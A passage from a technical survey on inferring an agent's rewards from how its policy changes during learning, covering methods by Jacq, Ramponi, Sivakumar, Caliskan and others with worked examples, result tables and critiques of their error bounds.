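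This works less well for the later American changes because several came close together. *Use of rapid Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) increases* (Brock, Washburn and Marvin, 2019) lists wider sharing of livers for the sickest patients, the addition of blood sodium to the score, and a delay and a cap on priority for liver cancer. The rise of INR after 2015 could reflect more than one of them.

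Outcomes would provide a more direct test. If doctors learn from experience, a hospital whose patients with high creatinine did unexpectedly well should afterwards favour such patients more than a hospital where they did badly. New rules and new patients would affect both hospitals in much the same way. Hüyük and colleagues had survival data but chose not to model outcomes, because they would have had to assume how much a death or a survival changes a doctor's beliefs. Comparing hospitals could avoid that assumption, since it requires only the direction of the change.

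Researchers would have to question the doctors to tell learning from a change in goals. Every year, they could show the doctors the same invented patients, ask how long each would live with and without a transplant, and ask the doctors to rank them for a liver. Using the same cases removes the effect of new patients, and asking for the doctors' own ranking reduces the effect of the allocation rules. The doctors have learned if their forecasts change and the ranking follows, but their goals have probably changed if the ranking changes while the forecasts stay the same. A survey that starts now can't recover what doctors believed in 2002, so this method would only work for future changes.

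## Learners in tasks with many states

Hüyük and colleagues treated each donor liver as a separate decision, but giving a liver to one patient also changes who is waiting when the next liver arrives. A Markov decision process, the setting that Ng and Russell studied, includes such effects because each action changes the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

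An agent's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.

Suppose a learner stands in a hall with two doors. The right door pays 0.7 coins and ends the game. The left door pays nothing but leads to a room with two levers. One lever pays 2 coins, the other pays nothing, and pulling either ends the game. A learner that pulls levers at random earns 1 coin in the room on average, so with no discounting (γ = 1) the left door has a value of 1 and the right door 0.7. Someone who sees the learner choose the left door more and more often could easily conclude that the left door itself pays more.

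### Working backwards from one improvement

In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) infer rewards from how a learner's policy changes. In their example, Bob, who speaks no Japanese, watches his friend Alice learn a Japanese board game by playing against her grandfather. They ask whether Bob could work out the rules and then beat both players.

In each state, the learner gets a bonus for unpredictability equal to a temperature α times the entropy of its policy there. For two equally likely actions, the bonus is 0.69α. The learner works out the values Q of its old policy π₁, including later bonuses, and then adopts a new policy π₂ that takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). This step is called a soft policy improvement. The new policy has the same form as the Boltzmann model with β = 1/α, but it uses the values of the old policy, which change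 with every improvement.

An observer who knows both policies can reverse the step:

1. Taking the logarithm of the new policy gives α ln π₂(a|s) = Q(s, a) − c(s), where c(s) is the same for every action in a state. If a learner at temperature 1 goes from choosing two actions equally often to choosing them 73% and 27% of the time, their values differ by ln(73/27), or about 1.
2. Each value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of continuing with the old policy: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Q(s′, a′) − α ln π₁(a′|s′)]. Here E is an average over the next state s′ and the old policy's action a′ there.
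3. Putting α ln π₂ in place of Q in that equation, and solving for the reward, gives

r̄(s, a) = α ln π₂(a|s) + αγE[KL(π₁ ‖ π₂ at s′)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the learner changed its policy in the next state. The third step ignores c(s), so the recovered reward r̄ equals the true reward minus c(s) plus the discounted average of c(s′). Jacq and colleagues prove that this difference doesn't change which policy is best.

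Suppose the learner in the hall starts by choosing at random everywhere, with α = 1. The bonus raises the value of the left door to 1.69, so after one improvement the learner goes left 73% of the time and pulls the good lever 88% of the time. The formula then gives the following rewards.

| Action | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left door | 0 | 0.12 |
| Right door | 0.7 | −1.31 |
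| Good lever | 2 | −0.13 |
| Bad lever | 0 | −2.13 |

The difference between the levers is correct, but the left door looks 1.43 coins better than the right one, when it actually pays 0.7 less. The formula attributes some of the lever room's value to the door that leads there. At this temperature, both sets of rewards still have the same best policy, which goes left 81% of the time.

That agreement depends on where the doors lead. If someone removed the levers, so that the left door ended the game, an agent trained on the recovered rewards would still prefer the left door and would usually miss the 0.7 coins. Jacq and colleagues note this weakness and can remove it, recovering the reward up to a constant, if the reward depends only on the state and actions have predictable results.

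Watching more improvements doesn't help with this ambiguity, because a soft improvement from any starting policy is the same under either set of rewards. A learner with the recovered rewards would therefore behave identically at every stage. Unlike the learner in the casino, which revealed gaps that a perfect expert would have hidden, this learner reveals no more about its rewards than an expert with the same entropy bonus would, but the observer doesn't have to wait for it to become an expert.

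### From policies to records

Jacq and colleagues first checked the formula in a small grid world, with both policies known exactly. The learner scored −19.7 when it moved at random and 0.72 after one soft improvement. An agent trained on the reward recovered from that single improvement scored 5.68, the highest possible.

In practice, an observer sees the learner's states and actions but not its policies. Jacq and colleagues therefore assume that the learner produces a batch of behaviour with each policy before changing it. The observer fits a policy to each batch, applies the formula to each consecutive pair, and looks for one reward function that explains all the improvements, allowing a different c(s) for each. In large tasks this search tended to get stuck on rewards that failed in unfamiliar states, so Jacq and colleagues started it from a reward chosen to reproduce the behaviour in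 the learner's last batch.

Larger batches give more accurate estimates. If the true split is 73/27 and the observer sees the state 15 times, the estimated difference in value is typically off by about 0.6, more than half of its true size. With 1,000 visits, the typical error is 0.07.

In the next test, the observer got 1,000 state-action pairs after each improvement and assumed a temperature of 0.7 when the true temperature was 0.3. According to the formula, that mistake multiplies every recovered reward by the same factor. Four learners used different rules, and only the first followed the rule the observer assumed.

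| Learner's rule | Improvements seen | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

On average, the observer beat three of the learners but trailed the Q-learner, which estimates action values directly from experience. The difference from the Q-learner was small compared with the variation between runs.

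Jacq and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots. The learner used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that collects a batch of experience with a fixed policy and then updates the policy. They scaled the scores so that the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1. They compared their results with published scores for Discriminator Actor-Critic, a method for imitating experts.

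| Robot | Observer of a learner | Imitator of an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher (an arm) | 1.54 | 0.99 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | 1.40 | 1.15 |
| Ant (four legs) | 1.53 | 1.12 |
| Hopper (one leg) | −0.99 | 0.99 |

The observer outperformed the learner on three robots out of four. The comparison with the imitator means little, because Jacq and colleagues stopped their learner early, whereas the imitator copied near-optimal experts, who leave little room for improvement. The observer also started from a copy of the learner's last policy and trained for another two million steps. Comparing it with a learner that had the same extra training with the true reward would have been a more demanding test.

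The Hopper result is a clear failure. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the robot fell over so often early in training that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding.

### Learners that follow a gradient

Many learning algorithms adjust the parameters of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network, rather than making soft improvements. Each update is a small step in the direction that most increases expected reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) present LOGEL, a method for these learners. LOGEL doesn't require every step to be an improvement, which they consider more realistic for both people and programs.

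They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let ω be the list of weights, and let G be a table of how much each feature's expected total changes when the learner raises each policy parameter by one unit. The observer can estimate G from the learner's behaviour, because the features are visible even though the rewards aren't. The learner's next step is then

new parameters − old parameters = step size × G × ω.

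This gives one linear equation for each parameter. Suppose a learner driver's policy has two parameters, one for acceleration and one for braking, and the features are distance covered and roughness of the ride. Raising the acceleration parameter by one unit adds 2 to distance and 1 to roughness, while raising the braking parameter adds 1 and 3. With a step size of 0.1, the driver raises the first parameter by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.2. The observer solves

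2ω₁ + ω₂ = 1
ω₁ + 3ω₂ = −2

and finds that the driver gives distance a weight of 1 and roughness a weight of −1. With more equations than unknowns, or several steps, the observer uses least squares.

The equations have a single solution only if, for every combination of features, changing the learner's parameters can change the total reward. A reward made only of c(s) terms, like the ones in the hall, adds the same amount to every policy's total, so its gradient is zero. The observer avoids this ambiguity by choosing features that can't express such a reward, but the inferred reward can then only be as accurate as those features allow.

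In practice the observer doesn't know the parameters or the step sizes either. LOGEL first fits a policy to each batch, as Jacq and colleagues do, and then alternates between estimating the step sizes and the weights. It can recover the weights only up to scale, because doubling every step size and halving every weight produces the same learning.

#### How much data it needs

When the observer knows the parameters and step sizes, Ramponi and colleagues prove that the error in the weights is at most of order

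√(dq/n) × (√(log(dq)/m) + √(dq)),

where d is the number of policy parameters, q the number of features, n the number of trajectories from each policy, and m the number of learning steps. Here a trajectory is one run through the task. The full bound has further factors for the size of the gradients, how well they distinguish the features, and the confidence level.

Watching more steps shrinks only the first term in the brackets. In the driving example, with those other factors held fixed, going from one step to infinitely many lowers the bound by about 37%, while quadrupling the trajectories from each policy halves it. More steps help only to a limited extent because G contains errors, and least squares gives biased answers when the table of coefficients is noisy.

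The bias didn't show up in their grid-world tests, where several steps with only five trajectories each were enough to recover the weights. One reason may be that they rescaled the true and recovered weights before comparing them, which hides any error that shrinks all the weights by the same factor.

LOGEL also has a proven bound for when the observer must infer the parameters. The bound covers only a single learning step of known size, and only policies whose actions follow a bell curve around a weighted sum of state features. No theorem covers the full method, which allows several steps of unknown size.

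#### Comparing the two methods

Ramponi and colleagues tested LOGEL on four kinds of learner in a grid world with five regions worth −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. It recovered the reward weights for all of them, including three that didn't follow a gradient. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the gradient learner and needed more steps than LOGEL for Q-learning and soft value iteration.

A gradient learner can mislead an observer who expects soft improvements. Suppose the game ends after one choice between two actions whose values differ by 1, and the learner has one parameter per action. With a step size of 0.1, the learner's first step changes its choice probabilities from 50/50 to about 51/49, and the soft-improvement formula at temperature 1 gives an estimated value difference of 0.05. The estimate is correct after 22 steps, when the probabilities reach 73/27, but rises to 2.7 after 100 steps.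 The distortion is worse with many states because a gradient learner adjusts its behaviour more slowly in states it rarely visits, so the observer would conclude that choices there hardly matter.

On the simulated robots, LOGEL found a useful reward for both Hopper and Reacher, though an agent trained on the Reacher reward learned slowly. Jacq and colleagues' method failed again on Hopper. Ramponi and colleagues plot these results without stating whether the observer beat the learner in the end. The Hopper comparison also favours LOGEL because it had to weigh only two features, forward movement and the size of the robot's actions, which are the main parts of the standard Hopper reward. Jacq and colleagues' method had to find a reward with a general neural network.

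A third method in the comparison, T-REX, makes a weaker assumption, that the learner's later behaviour tends to be better than its earlier behaviour. It doesn't require a model of how the learner updates its policy. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, designed it to infer a reward from behaviour ranked from worse to better, and showed that a learner's noisy progress could serve as the ranking. In Ramponi and colleagues' tests, it worked on Hopper but not on Reacher.

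The last test of LOGEL used a car learning to cross a junction in a traffic simulator. The car followed a rule-based policy, which has no gradient. After ten updates, LOGEL gave these weights, shown as shares of the total.

| Feature | True weight | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0.9980 | 0.9424 |
| Time | 0.0017 | 0.0401 |
| Jerk | 0.0003 | 0.0174 |
| Harsh slowing | 0 | 0 |

The recovered weights are in the right order, but their ratios are far off. One crash is as bad as about 590 time steps of delay under the true weights, but only 24 under the recovered ones. Ramponi and colleagues describe the two sets of weights as quite similar, but a car trained on the recovered reward could accept risks that the original learner was trying to avoid.

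### A policy that never holds still

These methods work best if the learner pauses between updates. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) dropped that condition in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*. Their learner updates its policy throughout, but in such small steps that neighbouring trajectories come from nearly the same policy. The observer groups neighbouring trajectories into bundles, fits one policy to each bundle, and treats the change in parameters between bundles as the learner's step. A neural network then estimates the reward that best explains the steps, so the observer doesn't have to choose features. The observer must know the step size and the form of the gradient update.

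Larger bundles reduce the effect of luck but mix policies that are further apart. Sivakumar and colleagues prove a bound on the average squared error in the first policy of a bundle. If B is the number of trajectories in a bundle, T the number of choices in each, and ε the most that action probabilities in any state can change from one policy to the next, the bound is

4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 log(N/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²,

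where N is the number of possible policies and δ sets the confidence level. The middle term falls as bundles grow and the other two rise.

The bound provides no assurance in the paper's own experiment. With the values used there, γ = 0.999 and B = 15, the first term is about 56,000 × ε. The squared error can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00002. Over 5,000 trajectories, changes that small could shift any action's probability by at most 9 percentage points in total, far too little for a learner to get from a random start to a good policy. The bound also concerns only the policy, and the paper proves nothing about the error in the reward.

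The method still worked in practice. The learner moved around a 7 × 7 grid with a goal worth 20 and penalties of 2 to 5 elsewhere, and the observer saw 5,000 trajectories of 15 steps. A new agent trained on the inferred reward scored 57.8 on average and the learner's own policy scored 57.5, so the new agent matched the learner but didn't clearly outperform it. Sivakumar and colleagues didn't compare these scores with those of another inference method.

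The learner's network had one hidden layer of 16 units. The observer's score was almost the same when it assumed 8 or 24 units, but fell to 46.9 when it assumed 32. With only the first 750 trajectories, the observer could recover the rough shape of the reward, although rewards in rarely visited squares remained uncertain.

### Several learners at once

When several agents learn together, each one's best policy depends on what the others are doing. *Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) gives the example of self-driving cars from different companies, one built to value speed and another safety. Each car observes the others' actions but not their rewards.

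MA-LfL extends the soft-improvement formula to several agents learning at once. As long as the agents' policies stay fixed between updates, each agent's environment includes the others. The formula then gives that agent's reward averaged over the others' actions, with the usual uncertainty about c(s). Because all the agents update at once, an update may leave an agent worse off, but the method depends only on how they update, not on whether they improve.

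Caliskan and colleagues tested the method with two agents on a 3 × 3 grid. In the first version, both agents were rewarded for reaching a goal and keeping apart. In the second, one agent was rewarded for staying close to its partner, and the partner was rewarded for keeping its distance. After about ten improvements, the average correlation between the inferred and true rewards was 0.54 in the first version and 0.44 in the second.

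These correlations are modest for a grid this small, though Caliskan and colleagues call them high. As a baseline, they compared two inferred rewards with a mismatched true reward and found correlations of 0.40 and 0.32, against 0.55 and 0.47 with the matching one. Correlation may be too strict a test, since a recovered reward can differ greatly from the true one and still lead to the same best policy, as in the hall. They didn't train an agent on the inferred rewards, which would have been more informative, so it is unknown whether an observer could outperform these learners.

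They also proved an error bound that the single-learner method had lacked. Suppose the observer's estimated reward predicts the logarithm of every action's probability after an improvement to within δ. The estimate is then within

αδ(1 + γ)

of the true reward, apart from the c(s) terms. This gives the observer a way to check an estimate, by using it to predict the next improvement. The condition is demanding, however, because it covers every action in every state. If the observer predicts a probability of 0.2% for an action that the learner takes 0.1% of the time, δ is already 0.69, and with α = 1 and γ = 0.96 the bound is 1.36 coins.

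### Policies that the observer can read directly

Recent work on language models avoids estimating policies from behaviour. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If training reaches the best trade-off, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Anyone who has both models can therefore calculate

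β × ln(new probability / old probability),

which equals the reward minus a constant for each prompt. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this log-ratio from one model as a training signal for another.

The calculation is close to Jacq and colleagues' formula, but the penalty changes the answer. Suppose training shifts the probabilities of two actions in a one-step choice from 60/40 to 73/27, with both α and β equal to 1. Under a soft improvement, the actions differ in value by about 1, because the calculation uses only the new policy. Under the penalty, they differ by about 0.59, because part of the preference existed before training.

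The log-ratio reveals less about the reward when an answer consists of many steps. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that it gives the differences between action values but not the values themselves, and that a policy partway through training may not match any consistent set of values. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) finds that when actions have random results, the two policies alone don't determine the exact reward, because the expected values of later states no longer cancel out.

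Another line of work assumes that the observer sees the learner's gradients. *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2020) introduced an observer that takes a random walk through the policy parameters, using the learner's gradients at nearby points to guide each step. In the long run, the walk visits each set of parameter values with a frequency proportional to exp(−β × cost), where β is here a parameter of the walk. The observer can therefore recover the learner's cost function from the logarithm of the frequencies. This function gives the total cost of each policy, not the reward in each state.

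Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023) bound the error after a finite number of steps in *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics*. Their learner restarts repeatedly, or many learners work in parallel, to reach enough different points. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses how well a version with a constant step size can follow a reward that suddenly changes.

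### Why one record is rarely enough

In the casino, the observer could estimate a gap from a single count, even though the learner might update after every coin. The methods for tasks with many states need the learner's policy at two or more moments. As with a Thompson learner, the observer can infer almost nothing about the underlying probabilities from one choice, so the learner must either pause between updates or change very slowly.

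A single long run can meet this condition, as it did for the PPO learners. Even then, a batch of 2,048 choices in a task with 1,000 states averages about two visits per state, and robots rarely return to exactly the same position. So the observer has to rely on a neural network to guess how the learner would act in states it hardly visited. Jacq and colleagues point out that the problem is harder if the learner updates after every action.

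The existing guarantees cover different parts of the problem.

| Method | What the observer must know | Guarantee for the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Jacq and colleagues | Temperature, discount factor, effects of actions | Exact, apart from c(s), if both policies are known exactly |
| Caliskan and colleagues | The same | A bound if predictions are accurate for every action in every state |
| Ramponi and colleagues | Reward features and the form of the policy | A bound if parameters and step sizes are known, or for one step with bell-curve policies |
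| Sivakumar and colleagues | Step size and gradient rule | None |

None of these results bounds the error when the learner's update rule differs from the one the observer assumes, although several experiments worked despite such a mismatch. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid estimating successive policies, but their bounds for tasks with many states require a noisily rational learner whose estimates improve fast enough. Nobody has proved a lower bound like Guo and colleagues' for these tasks, so it isn't known how much of the remaining error a better method could remove.
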